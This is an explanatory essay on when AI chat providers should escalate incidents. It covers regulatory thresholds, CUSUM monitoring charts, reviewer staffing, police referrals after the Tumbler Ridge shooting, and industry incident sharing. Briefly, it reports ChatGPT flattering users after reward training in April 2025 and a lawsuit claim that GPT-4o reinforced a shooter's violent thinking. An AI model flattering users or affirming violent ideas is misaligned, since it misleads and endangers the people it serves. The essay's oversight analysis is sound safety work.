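Financial regulation sets a threshold for escalating repeated smaller failures. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), banks and other financial companies must report major computer failures. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024), a major incident must affect a critical service and usually has to pass at least two further tests, such as affecting more than 10% of the service's clients or more than 100,000 clients, or lasting more than 24 hours. Smaller failures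 count as one major incident if they happened at least twice within six months, have the same apparent root cause, and would qualify as major when combined. Companies have to check for such groups every month.

Suppose a training error makes the invented service give wrong doses to 60,000 users in voice conversations in April and to 70,000 other users in text conversations in July, for three days each time. Neither episode reaches 100,000 users, but together they affect 130,000 and last more than 24 hours, so a rule like DORA's would require the provider to treat them as one major incident.

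A grouping rule covers only the kinds of harm that companies can add up under it. Springlex's *Recurring incidents* (2024) reproduces a similar rule from an EU cybersecurity regulation, which counts grouped failures only if their combined financial loss is large enough. Under that rule, the 130,000 wrong doses would not count unless they also caused a large enough financial loss.

The rule also depends on knowing what caused the incidents. Gomez and colleagues propose grouping incidents that share a technical fault, a model capability or a context of use, with a separate time limit for each category. A provider can check for a technical fault by replaying conversations on different versions. Establishing that two users became deluded for the same reason is much harder.

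### Legal tests that nobody can measure

One kind of serious incident under the AI Act is an infringement of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. To apply that test when an alarm goes off, a provider would need to have already listed the relevant laws, decided what infringes each one, and worked out how an infringement would show up in its data.

Very precise thresholds create a different problem because they can exclude serious incidents. Some thresholds in SB 53 are met only when more than 50 people are killed or seriously hurt, or property damage exceeds $1 billion. Gomez and colleagues note that a security breach causing documented psychological harm among 10,000 users would fall below both. They prefer DORA's approach, which sets several moderate thresholds that a company can check against its own records.

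Gomez and Machado (2026), in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, suggest choosing measurable proxies before an incident occurs. To check for unfair treatment, the invented service could send 10,000 pairs of loan questions a week that differ only in the customer's name, and escalate if the error rates for two groups differ by more than two percentage points. A gap that large would give lawyers a reason to investigate, though it would not prove that the provider had broken the law. The timing of the investigation would not depend on how worried anyone felt.

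### Treating a standing condition as an event

A standing condition is a continuing low-level harm spread over many people, with no clear start, end or single event, such as emotional dependence on a companion app. Gomez and colleagues point out that a rule written for events will either be triggered by the mere presence of such a harm, so that the alarm never stops and people ignore it, or not be triggered at all, so that nobody ever has to act.

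Thresholds are hard to set in one test case, which relies partly on OpenAI's estimate of how many weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Some users show these signs every week, so there is no single moment at which to raise the alarm. A threshold based only on their number could be crossed because of a hard winter, even if the chat tool had not changed.

One proposal is that an organisation state in advance its tolerance for a continuing harm, meaning the highest level it will accept before it must act. A change in the harm's rate, severity or distribution then triggers escalation.

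One model for escalation thresholds is the impact tolerance that British banks and insurers must set for each important service. *Operational resilience* (2022), guidance from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises these companies, defines it as the maximum tolerable disruption, measured in time and sometimes in other ways. A bank might decide that customers must never be unable to make payments for more than 24 hours. Its board must approve the limit and review it regularly, and the bank must test whether it could stay within the limit in severe but plausible situations.

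The comparison is weaker than it first appears, because frequency is what matters for a standing condition. The Prudential Regulation Authority tells companies to set the limit for a single disruption and ignore how often disruptions happen.

Limits on card fraud are a closer match, because fraud never stops either. EU rules let payment companies skip some identity checks if their fraud rate is low enough. The limits published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, are 0.13% for remote card payments of up to €100, 0.06% for up to €250 and 0.01% for up to €500. Under the British version of the rules, *Exemptions from strong customer authentication*, a company that exceeds its limit for two consecutive quarters must immediately stop using the exemption for that type of payment and tell the authorities how it will bring the rate down.

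Three features of the fraud rule are worth copying: the limit is stricter where each failure costs more, the consequence is fixed in advance, and a company that exceeds the limit loses a privilege it wants to keep. The rule's two-quarter period is too long for a chat tool, though, because the invented service would release six versions in that time.

### A working rule for the invented service

Suppose 0.1% of the invented service's conversations, or 50,000 a week, contain a bad response, which the provider defines in writing as one that could seriously endanger the user. To choose a tolerance, the board can use a method the Prudential Regulation Authority suggests to banks, which is to imagine steadily worse disruptions until one is unacceptable. If follow-up surveys indicate that one bad response in 500 leads to someone needing medical care, the present rate means 100 people a week. A rate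 of 0.15% would mean 150 people, and 0.2% would mean 200. The board decides 150 is the most it will accept and sets the tolerance at 0.15%.

A threshold set only as a rate would allow more harm as the service grows. With 20 million users, 0.15% would mean 30,000 people a week. DORA includes an absolute limit of 100,000 clients for this reason, since 10% of a big company's clients is a very large number. The invented service also has a ceiling of 75,000 bad responses a week, so it has to become safer as it grows.

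The provider now has three rules, for three kinds of problem.

| Problem | Trigger | Who must hear about it |
|---|---|---|
| A single grave event | One confirmed case from the short list | The head of safety, immediately |
| A sudden change | Strong evidence that the rate has doubled | The manager on call, the same day |
| A standing condition | A four-week rate above 0.15%, or more than 75,000 bad responses a week | The chief executive and the board, within a week |

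With 20,000 randomly chosen conversations a day, the four-week rate is based on 560,000 conversations. At a true rate of 0.15%, about 840 of them would contain a bad response. The margin of error would be about 7% of that rate, which is precise enough for a board to act on.

A provider accepts some level of harm whether or not it states a tolerance, but without a stated tolerance, nobody outside the company knows what that level is. People may still object that the board has agreed to let 150 people a week come to harm. The more practical danger is that staff treat the tolerance as a target and stop improving once they are below it. The provider can counter this by lowering the tolerance whenever the rate has stayed well below it for several months.

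### How a cumulative-sum chart detects a doubling

Four weeks is a long time to wait if a new version doubles the rate overnight. A daily limit is faster but unreliable with small samples. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart, like the one the English hospital system uses, adds up the evidence from day to day, so several slightly bad days together can raise an alarm.

The chart uses each day's sample to test whether the rate of bad responses is still 0.1% or has doubled to 0.2%. A bad response is twice as likely at the 0.2% rate, so it adds the logarithm of 2 to the score. Any other response is very slightly less likely at that rate, so it subtracts a small amount.

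day's change = bad responses × ln(0.002 ÷ 0.001) + other responses × ln(0.998 ÷ 0.999)

= bad responses × 0.693 − other responses × 0.0010015

The provider adds the day's change to the previous score. If the result is below zero, the provider resets the score to zero so that a long run of good days cannot hide a later problem. It raises the alarm when the score reaches 7.

With 20,000 conversations a day, the provider expects 20 bad responses at the normal rate and 40 after a doubling:

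- normal rate: 20 × 0.693 − 19,980 × 0.0010015 = −6.1 a day
- doubled rate: 40 × 0.693 − 19,960 × 0.0010015 = +7.7 a day

A typical day at the doubled rate is therefore enough to reach 7. With only 1,000 conversations a day, the doubled rate produces two bad responses and the score rises much more slowly:

- doubled rate: 2 × 0.693 − 998 × 0.0010015 = +0.387 a day
- time to reach 7: 7 ÷ 0.387 = about 18 days

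In this example, the tool handles 20,000 conversations a day and the fault begins on day 4. Real counts vary, so the alarm may come a little earlier or later.

| Day | Bad responses | Day's change | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | −4.8 | 0 |
| 2 | 31 | +1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 19 | −6.8 | 0 |
| 4 | 37 | +5.7 | 5.7 |
| 5 | 41 | +8.4 | 14.1 (alarm) |

With a threshold of 7, the chart will average at least e⁷, or about 1,100, updates between false alarms if the rate never changes. That is about three years of daily updates, but only 46 days of hourly ones.

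The larger sample is worth paying for. The service has about 7.1 million conversations a day, so if the rate of bad responses doubles, users get about 7,100 more of them each day. Over an 18-day delay that adds up to almost 130,000, compared with 7,100 for a one-day delay. With the small sample, a simple daily limit would be even slower. To keep false alarms as rare, the provider would have to set the limit at six bad responses in 1,000 conversations, and after a doubling it would take about 60 days on average to reach that limit.

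These figures assume that the classifier makes no mistakes. If it wrongly flags one conversation in 1,000, the measured rate is 0.2% in normal times and 0.3% after the true rate doubles. This makes the change harder to detect. Even a chart adjusted for the new rates would need about 32 days with the small sample, or nearly two days with the large one. Human reviewers could instead check every flag. The large sample would produce about 40 flags on a normal day, which would take one reviewer a little over three hours at five minutes each.

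### Baselines that move

A chart set to detect a doubling is slow to detect smaller increases. With these settings, the score tends to rise only when the true rate is above about 0.144%. If the rate settled at 0.13%, the alarm would go off only after a run of unusually bad days, on average after roughly six weeks with the large sample and eight months with the small one. A second chart, set to detect a 20% increase, would take about 19 days to detect an increase of that size with the large sample. The four-week tolerance also limits how far the rate can creep up unnoticed.

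Updating the baseline with every version would hide a slow rise, as it would with flattery. If the rate grows by 5% a month, a chart that keeps the original 0.1% baseline starts to climb steadily in the eighth month, but one reset each month is unlikely to show the rise. The provider should keep the original baseline until the board approves a change. It should lower the baseline when the tool improves. Otherwise, if one version halves the rate to 0.05% and the next doubles it back to 0.1%, the increase would look normal on the chart.

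The rate can also change because people use the tool differently. Suppose 1% of responses about health are bad, compared with 0.05% of all others. If health conversations grow from 5% to 10% of the total, the overall rate rises by almost half even though the model hasn't changed. The hospital system adjusts for such shifts by calculating an expected risk for each patient from factors that include age, sex, other illnesses and type of admission (Cecil, Bottle and colleagues, 2018, *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system*). The invented service could likewise calculate an expected rate for each subject.

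That adjustment belongs in the CUSUM chart, which is meant to detect a faulty version, and not in the tolerance. A dangerous answer is just as bad for the user who gets it when health questions have become more popular.

A new version should start with its own chart, so that good results from the old one don't count in its favour. The provider can also start the new score at 3.5 instead of zero. With a sample of 1,000 conversations a day, this would roughly halve the time needed to detect a doubling, to about nine days. The drawback is a chance of at most 3% that a sound version sets off an alarm before its score first falls back to zero. That risk seems acceptable in the weeks when a new fault is most likely to appear. People still need to label a fresh sample to check the classifier on each new version.

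### Small groups and many charts

Suppose teenagers account for 2% of conversations, and an update raises their rate of bad responses from 0.1% to 0.5%. The overall rate rises only to 0.108%, which will not trigger an alarm on the main chart. A separate chart for teenagers, using the 400 of their conversations in the main sample each day, would take about a week to show the problem. If the provider sampled 5,000 conversations with teenagers each day, it would probably detect the problem on the first day.

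The hospital unit withholds an alert if it would have expected fewer than five deaths in the group. This prevents alarms based on a handful of cases but leaves small groups less protected. A similar rule would hold back the week-old alarm about teenagers, because the provider would have expected only about three bad responses by then.

The same answer can also do more damage to some people than to others. Gomez and colleagues compare a chatbot reinforcing a delusion in someone who has psychosis and in someone who doesn't. Companies already try to predict users' ages and detect signs of mental illness, but severity scales ignore this information. The researchers would raise the severity score for vulnerable people. A provider could instead set a lower tolerance for them, say 0.05% for teenagers, and so avoid deciding how many harmed adults equal one harmed child.

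Every extra group adds another chart that can go off by chance. The hospital unit sets each chart's limit to give a 0.1% chance of a false alarm in a year. Because it was monitoring 122 groups at about 135 trusts, it could expect up to 17 false alarms a year. Cecil and colleagues calculate that chance alone might explain 49 of the 255 alerts in their study, or 19%. Chance also makes alarms look more useful than they are. The risk of death fell by 61% in the nine months after an alert, but a chart tends to alarm when a rate is unusually high, and some of those rates would have fallen anyway.

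If the invented service ran 40 indicators for 25 groups, it would have 1,000 charts. With a threshold of 7, they could produce as many as 330 false alarms a year. To guarantee an average of no more than four, the provider would need a threshold of

ln(1,000 × 365 ÷ 4) = 11.4

Detecting a doubling would then take 30 days instead of 18 with a sample of 1,000 a day, and between one and two days with 20,000. The provider could use both levels, alerting an analyst at a score of 7 and the manager who can withdraw the version at 11.4.

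### Who should set the tolerance

The provider has the data and understands the product, but it loses money when it withdraws a version. Gomez and colleagues note that developers are usually the only ones who can see a hazard early, and that they have the least reason to report it. If nobody else sets a baseline, each company will choose its own.

Other industries differ in who sets the threshold. A bank's board approves its impact tolerances, and a regulator can ask to see the reasoning. The law sets the threshold for card fraud. For hospital deaths, a university sets the threshold and runs the charts, and the regulator gets a copy of every alert, including those the university decides not to send to the hospital. The hospital arrangement is the most attractive for chat tools, because the organisation under scrutiny can neither change the threshold nor hide an alert. But it depends on every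 English hospital recording deaths and diagnoses in the same national database.

Chat tools have no shared limit for escalation. OpenAI counts users with possible signs of psychosis or mania, while Anthropic counts conversations with the potential to disempower people, so one limit could not apply to both. Gomez and colleagues propose agreeing on categories of harm first, then measuring them continuously, and only then setting limits. That order makes sense for a shared limit, but it could take years. Meanwhile, a single company can start with its own definition. Its board should approve the limit after hearing from clinicians and from people who represent the most vulnerable users, and the managers responsible for growth should not have a veto. If the company publishes the definition, the baseline, the limit and the date of every change, outsiders can at least see when it raises the limit.

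## What happens after an alarm

An alarm can concern the chat tool or one of its users. If dangerous answers double after an update, the provider has to fix the tool. If a user describes plans to shoot people, the provider has to decide what to do about that person, even if the tool responded well. After an alarm about a user in June 2025, OpenAI suspended the account but did not tell the police. Eight months later, the user killed eight people.

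### Five steps from alarm to action

Both kinds of alarm go through the same steps.

| Step | A fault in the tool | A dangerous user |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | An analyst rules out a broken classifier | Software puts threats against a named person ahead of vague ones |
| Human review | Clinicians read a sample of the flagged answers | A trained reviewer reads the whole conversation and earlier ones |
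| Decision | The manager on call decides whether to withdraw the version | A safety officer chooses between help, suspension and the police |
| Remedy | Engineers restore the previous version | Staff carry out the decision |
| Check | Analysts measure the rate again the next day | Staff look for new accounts by the same person |

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company handles violent users. Classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and other software flag accounts or conversations. Trained staff then read the flagged material in context, including any pattern of behaviour over time, and dismiss it, ban the user or pass the case on. A small number of cases go to a deeper investigation that uses "structured criteria", which OpenAI has not specified. The company notifies the police when conversations indicate an "imminent and credible risk" of harm to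 others. Users can appeal against a ban.

### Remedies by speed and reach

The times in the table are rough judgements, apart from the rollback, which is based on ChatGPT's in April 2025.

| Remedy | Time once staff decide | Who is affected | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the system prompt | Hours | Everyone | Often only a partial fix |
| Roll back to an earlier version | About a day | Everyone | Brings back the earlier version's faults |
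| Limit a feature or subject | Hours to weeks | Everyone, or a group such as teenagers | Blocks harmless uses too |
| Offer help, such as a crisis line | Seconds, if automatic | One user | The user may ignore it |
| End the chat | Seconds, if automatic | One user | The user can start another |
| Suspend the account | Minutes | One user | The user can open another account |
| Notify a parent or trusted contact | Minutes | One user and their family | Needs a linked account, and some homes are unsafe |
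| Tell the police | Hours | One user and possible victims | Nobody can undo a wrongful arrest |

A provider can use a quick, partial remedy while it prepares a better one. At the invented service, the medicine fault adds 10,000 bad conversations a week, or about 60 an hour. If a rollback takes 24 hours, the fault adds about 1,430 bad conversations before it is fixed. If a new system prompt halved the hourly rate after four hours, the total would fall to about 830.

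Limiting what a chat tool says about a subject is the least selective remedy. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would give less detail about past mass attacks, even when other websites provide it. According to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026), the limits apply whatever the user's age or reason for asking. A historian will get the same reduced answer as someone planning to copy an attack, but the company doesn't have to work out which of them is asking.

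### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, shot her mother and stepbrother at home. She then went to her former school, where she killed an educational assistant and five students aged 12 and 13 before killing herself. This police account comes from Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), which relays reporting by the Guardian. Another 27 people were injured.

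OpenAI's software had flagged her conversations about gun violence in June 2025. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (Van Dort, 2026) reports that about a dozen employees reviewed them. After internal discussion, the company banned the account but decided the conversations did not meet its criteria for telling the police. She later opened a second account, which OpenAI found only after the police had named her, according to eWEEK's *OpenAI Discovers Mass Shooter's Secret ChatGPT Account*.

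OpenAI does not dispute that it banned the account and did not alert the police. In April 2026 Altman told the community he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the police, as quoted in Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late*. The Next Web (2026) reported that British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient".

The remaining facts are in dispute. In *오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯*, a column for a South Korean news site, the lawyer Jeong Ho-seon (2026) counts seven lawsuits filed by victims and families in April and 30 more filed in September by students, staff and others. British Columbia filed its own on 21 September. It is seeking damages for public costs, such as a replacement school, and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence.

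The plaintiffs' first main claim is that OpenAI was negligent because it recognised a danger and failed to report it. Their second is that ChatGPT, and GPT-4o in particular, was a defective product that accepted and reinforced the shooter's violent thinking. Gomez and colleagues excluded this case from their escalation scheme because they judged that AI had not caused the attack, a judgement that the second claim challenges.

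The plaintiffs also allege that safety staff recommended contacting the police. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, the province alleges in its lawsuit that Altman and other leaders overruled them, citing whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. Jeong reports that OpenAI denies particular executives took part in the decision and says the conversations justified a ban but did not meet its higher threshold for a referral. No court has yet ruled on who made the decision.

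Outsiders cannot easily judge how specific the threats were. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said OpenAI had refused to give the province the shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*).

No one has shown that a report would have prevented the attack. The police would have needed to identify her, find grounds to act, and do something that still had an effect eight months later. A visit in June might have led to treatment or the removal of weapons, or the police might only have filed a note.

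Detection worked in this case, at least for the first account, and people read the conversations. The failure, if a court finds one, was in the decision about how to respond. The staff could have applied OpenAI's rule correctly and still left people in danger, because a rule that requires imminent danger is too narrow for an attack that is months away.

### What OpenAI changed

Sixteen days after the shooting, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company had made its criteria for referring accounts to law enforcement more flexible (O'Leary, 2026, *OpenAI's Letter to Minister Solomon*). It made the change because someone planning violence may never mention the target, means and timing to ChatGPT. It had also brought in mental health and behavioural experts to help with difficult cases. OpenAI wrote that under the new criteria it would refer the account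 it had banned in June 2025. It also promised to better detect people who evade bans and to set up a direct contact with the Royal Canadian Mounted Police.

The statement about the June account is significant, but it is weak evidence that the new criteria work. OpenAI rewrote them with this case in mind, so they were bound to cover it. A better test would have reviewers apply the criteria to a mixed set of old cases without knowing how each one ended.

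OpenAI has since extended its remedies for teenagers and violent users. In July 2026 it began telling parents with linked accounts when it bans a teenager for breaking its rules on violence, as Moon (2026), in *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off*, reported. On 30 October it published *Community safety report and new protections for teens*. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) gives a detailed summary:

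- ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically if the user seems fixated on violence or on seriously harming someone.
- OpenAI may pause an account after several such endings, and is working on alerts to parents when it does.
- Teenagers will get less practical information about weapons and security systems, even if they show no violent intent.
- OpenAI will publish a Community Safety Report twice a year. The first, due in early 2027, will deal with July to December 2026.

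The company also disclosed that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September.

### Why 200 referrals say little about the threshold

Two hundred referrals a quarter is about 15 a week, from a service with roughly a billion weekly users. That could be far too few or far too many. The table shows two imaginary companies that make the same number of referrals.

| | Company A | Company B |
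|---|---|---|
| Users who pose a serious danger | 250 | 2,500 |
| Referrals | 200 | 200 |
| Referrals about dangerous users | 150 | 20 |
| Dangerous users not referred | 100 | 2,480 |
| Referrals about other people | 50 | 180 |

Companies A and B make the same number of referrals, but Company A refers 60% of the dangerous users and 75% of its referrals are correct, while Company B refers fewer than 1% of those users and 10% of its referrals are correct. Readers couldn't see this difference in a report that gave only the total number of referrals.

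Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that OpenAI gave no figure for an earlier quarter, no breakdown by country or type of threat, and no number of arrests or charges. Without an earlier figure, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much difference the looser criteria made. Even if an earlier figure showed a rise, it could have come from more users, better detection or more violence.

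OpenAI said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots and linked to two news reports. One is about a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI alerted the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. Police held the farmer for 54 days, then released him with an electronic tag and an order not to approach his son. His lawyer denies his guilt and complains that OpenAI supplied only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. The referral may have saved the boy's life, but the arrest doesn't prove that, and we can't judge the other 198 or more referrals from two examples that OpenAI chose.

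OpenAI already publishes better figures on government requests, showing both how many it receives and how many lead to disclosure. From July to December 2025, it received 75 requests for the content of users' accounts and disclosed data in 62 cases, affecting 84 accounts. It also received ten emergency requests and disclosed data in one.

The equivalent for referrals would be the number of conversations flagged, reviewed and referred, along with what the police found. "No further action" should be a separate category from "unfounded", since the police may lack the time or legal power to act on a real threat.

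Missed cases are harder to count, but a provider can estimate them. Suppose the invented service's reviewers decide against referring 10,000 conversations to the police in one quarter. If an outside panel reads a random 500 of these and concludes that five should have been referred, the reviewers missed an estimated 100 cases, with a plausible range from 30 to 230. The estimate excludes conversations that the software never flagged, so the panel should also read a sample of those.

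OpenAI has promised "relevant data" in its report but has not said which measures it will include. It could publish a second total, larger or smaller than 200, and outsiders would still be no better able to judge the threshold.

### Anthropic's two known referrals

Less is public about how Anthropic makes such decisions. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) describes two cases that became known through police records and journalists.

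On a Friday afternoon in August 2026, a Claude user claimed to have bought a rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive as his target. Anthropic told the San Francisco police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday and banned the account. The man said he had been joking, and by early September the police had not arrested him. Six weeks after his messages, early on a Saturday morning, a woman in Florida told Claude that she would shoot up the local sheriff's office. The next night she wrote that she had a new gun. Anthropic's software flagged the messages, staff read them, and the company reported her. According to the sheriff, she told investigators that she used Claude as a diary. She now faces a felony charge.

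Brinsa criticizes Anthropic's policies for explaining what the company may do, but not who decides, how quickly, against what threshold, or what happens to conversations that fall below it. He does not argue that Anthropic should have stayed silent. In the San Francisco case, more than three days passed between a threat against a named person and the call to the police. Without a time for each step, outsiders can't tell whether the software was slow to flag the messages, the messages sat in a queue over the weekend, or staff disagreed about what to do.

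OpenAI publishes more. It has described the stages of review, a general standard and a number of referrals. But the "imminent and credible" standard, combined with flexible criteria, could justify almost any decision. Neither company has published enough for an outsider to predict what would happen to a given conversation.

### When reviewers cannot keep up

A dozen employees looked at the Tumbler Ridge account, so a shortage of reviewers does not explain that decision. But many flagged conversations get much less attention. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that must go through millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up with the disturbing content.

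Even a small shortage of reviewers creates long delays, because unread cases accumulate. Suppose the invented service's software flags 12,000 conversations a week for possible violence. At five minutes each, reading them takes 1,000 hours, which is a week's work for 25 full-time reviewers. With only 24, the service falls behind by 480 conversations a week. After ten weeks, 4,800 are waiting, and a newly flagged conversation will wait about three days if the team reads them in order.

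A team also needs spare capacity for surges. After a widely reported attack, many people ask the chat tool about it, and some of their questions will set off the classifier. If flags double for one week, a team of 30 will end that week with 9,600 unread conversations and need another four weeks to clear them. A team of 25 would never catch up without help, because ordinary work already fills its time.

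Triage can get the most urgent cases reviewed sooner. Suppose 120 of the conversations flagged each week describe a serious threat, and software moves the 1,200 most worrying conversations to a fast queue. If the software catches 90% of the serious threats, reviewers can read 108 of them within the hour, but the other 12 wait in the slow queue with thousands of crime stories and angry jokes. The provider should have reviewers read a random sample of the slow queue every day to find out what the software is missing.

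The fast queue also has to be staffed all night. Keeping one reviewer on duty at all times takes 168 hours a week, the work of just over four people before allowing for holidays and sickness. The provider of a small companion app may not be able to afford that, but could share an on-call team with other providers.

Most flags for rare conditions are false, so reviewers spend most of their day dismissing cases and may begin to dismiss real threats out of habit. Five minutes is also too short to review a conversation that has lasted for months. OpenAI points out that a message can look harmless alone but worrying as part of a longer pattern. Software could summarise the history, but a summary that omits one sentence about a gun could mislead everyone who relies on it.

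### Checking that the remedy worked

The shooter's second account shows why providers should not close a case once they ban an account. A ban stops one account from using the tool, but the provider also loses sight of someone who may still be dangerous. Staff should look for signs of a new account in the following weeks, and decide separately whether anyone is at risk.

Alerts to parents need testing as well. The Youth AI Safety Institute, an arm of Common Sense Media, published its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* in October 2026. It covers more than 4,000 test prompts from before and after OpenAI launched its version for teenagers. Testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and no alert arrived. A real teenager's account might have triggered alerts that the test accounts did not, especially if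 the system relies on a longer history. But a parent who has linked an account will probably assume that no alert means nothing is wrong, so an alert that fails can be worse than none. OpenAI could run the same test every week at little cost.

Repairs to the tool are easier to check. The hypothetical service's daily sample should contain about 20 bad responses at the normal rate and 40 if the rate doubles. If the provider judges a rollback successful only when the next day's count is below 30, that judgment will be wrong less than 5% of the time, whether or not the rollback worked. The provider should then check for side effects, such as the return of an older fault.

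Appeals provide another check. If reviewers overturn 200 of 1,000 appealed suspensions, the original decisions need attention. A low number of appeals is weak evidence that the suspensions were right, because someone the provider has wrongly accused of planning violence may leave rather than appeal.

### The dispute over warning the police

The argument for a duty to warn is that a provider may be the only party to know that someone is planning an attack, and the possible victims cannot protect themselves from a threat they don't know about. Therapists already have such a duty in some places. In Tarasoff (1976), California's Supreme Court ruled that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. Van Dort discusses a legal framework for reporting serious online threats, which would replace each company's private judgement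 with a common rule.

Unlike a therapist, who has met the patient and can ask another question, a provider's reviewer has only a transcript, often from a stranger in another country. The transcript may be fiction, a joke or a diary, and a mistaken report to the police can lead to armed officers being sent to someone's home.

How sure a provider should be before it calls the police depends on the costs of both mistakes. If it wants to minimise expected harm, it should refer someone when

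p × q × H > (1 − p) × C

where p is the chance that the person would attack, q is the chance that a report would prevent the attack, H is the harm an attack would do, and C is the harm of a mistaken report. Suppose an attack is 1,000 times as bad as a mistaken report. If the police could always prevent it, the provider should refer anyone with more than about a 0.1% chance of attacking. If they could prevent only one attack in ten, the threshold would be about 1%.

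Even at the higher threshold, 99 of every 100 people who only just qualified would never have attacked anyone. Supporters of a duty to warn can reply that preventing massacres justifies reporting these people. Opponents can reply that the calculation leaves out people's right not to be treated as suspects, and that no reviewer can distinguish a 0.1% chance from a 1% chance by reading a chat. The formula doesn't settle this disagreement, but it does imply that the less the police can do with a report, the stronger the evidence should be before a provider sends one. The unanswered question of whether a report would have helped in Tumbler Ridge therefore matters for setting the reporting threshold as well as for the lawsuits.

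A strict legal duty could also lead providers to report too much. If the law punished companies for failing to report but not for mistaken reports, they would have an incentive to pass on doubtful cases, and the police would face the same problem with false alarms as the companies' reviewers.

Fear of being reported may stop people from seeking help. Someone with unwanted violent thoughts might talk to a chat tool because it feels safer than telling a doctor, and a good answer could direct them to treatment. If they expect a visit from the police, they may say nothing or move to a tool that nobody monitors. They would then go without help, and the provider would miss the warning. Nobody knows how many people react this way. OpenAI's published approach partly addresses the concern. It reserves police referrals for danger to others, and offers crisis resources and contact with trusted people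 to users who may harm themselves.

Companies worry that searching for dangerous conversations could leave them more liable than if they had never looked, which Jeong calls a paradox. A court may regard a provider that uses software and staff for this search as having control over the risk. The provider can also face claims either for reporting a conversation or for failing to report it. Jeong explains that no South Korean statute requires a private platform to report plans for ordinary violent crime, but voluntarily handing over a user's conversations could breach privacy law unless there was an urgent threat to someone's life or body.

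The worry is reasonable, but not monitoring protects a company less than it seems to. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs also challenge how ChatGPT responded, and a company that did no monitoring could face the same claim. Jeong does not think providers can give up detection. He concludes that they need to settle in advance how they will decide what to do when they find something.

### Rules to settle in advance

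Jeong recommends assessing how specific the threat is, whether there is an identifiable target and how soon the violence might happen. He also wants companies to specify who makes the decision and to keep an unalterable record of the reasons and the chain of approval. The invented service could turn these recommendations into a written rule like this one.

| What reviewers find | Action | Who decides | Time limit |
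|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction, news, history or an obvious joke | Close the case | Reviewer | None |
| Fixation on violence, with no sign of a plan | Offer help and give more cautious answers | Reviewer | One day |
| Apparent intent, with the target, means or timing unclear | Suspend the account and have a threat specialist investigate | Senior reviewer | Four hours |
| A credible plan or threat to kill or seriously injure someone | Tell the police and suspend the account | Safety officer on duty | One hour |

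The Tumbler Ridge account might have fallen in the third row, but that depends on conversations that remain private. Under this rule, suspending an account starts an investigation. The specialist must state in writing whether anyone is in danger, and must not treat a distant date as proof of safety.

The safety officer should be a named person with a deputy and the authority to call the police without asking the chief executive. If reviewers recommend a referral and the officer refuses, both should record their reasons, and an outside clinician or threat expert should see every refusal within a day. This would prevent a senior manager from quietly overruling staff and protect a manager later accused of doing so, though it would not guarantee the right decision.

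For each serious case, the provider should preserve the full conversation including the tool's replies, the criteria in force at the time, each person's recommendation and the time of every step. Investigators could then establish what staff knew without relying on whistleblowers or memory. These records are extremely sensitive, so the provider should store them separately from ordinary logs, restrict and record access, and delete them after a fixed period unless a court needs them. When the provider refers someone to the police, it should include enough of the surrounding conversation for them to recognise a joke or a story.

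The provider can rehearse these steps before a real threat arrives. Each month it could add 20 invented threats and 20 harmless look-alikes, such as passages from a crime novel, to the reviewers' queue. If staff escalate only 14 of the threats, or take nine hours to reach one that arrives on a Saturday night, managers will know which step to fix.

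## Sharing incidents outside the company: the law and the aviation model

A provider that withdraws a faulty version protects its own users, but people who use other companies' tools may still be in danger. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood their clearance from air traffic control. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United told its own pilots about the danger, but nobody warned the pilots at TWA.

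### Why one company's warning matters to others

Companies that use the same model can find its faults sooner if they share reports. Suppose five of them each receive an average of one report a month about the same fault. If an analyst needs three reports to recognise a pattern, each company on its own will wait about three months. If they pool their reports, the wait falls to about 18 days.

Different companies' models can develop the same fault if they are trained in the same way. A reward based on thumbs-up clicks helped make ChatGPT flatter its users in April 2025. Any competitor planning a similar reward could learn from OpenAI's public account what to test for first.

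The company with the data usually has the least reason to share it. Suppose a report would cost a provider $5 million in lawsuits and lost customers but prevent $20 million of harm to people who use other companies' tools. The threat of a fine may not persuade the provider to report. California's SB 53, which covers the most powerful "frontier" models, caps penalties at $1 million per violation.

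The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement between companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, to share warnings privately. It covers exploitable flaws, unauthorised access to models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The institute found few details of how companies use it. The agreement focuses on dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, so a company that discovered its tool was making users dependent would probably have no duty to tell the others.

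### Aviation's two channels

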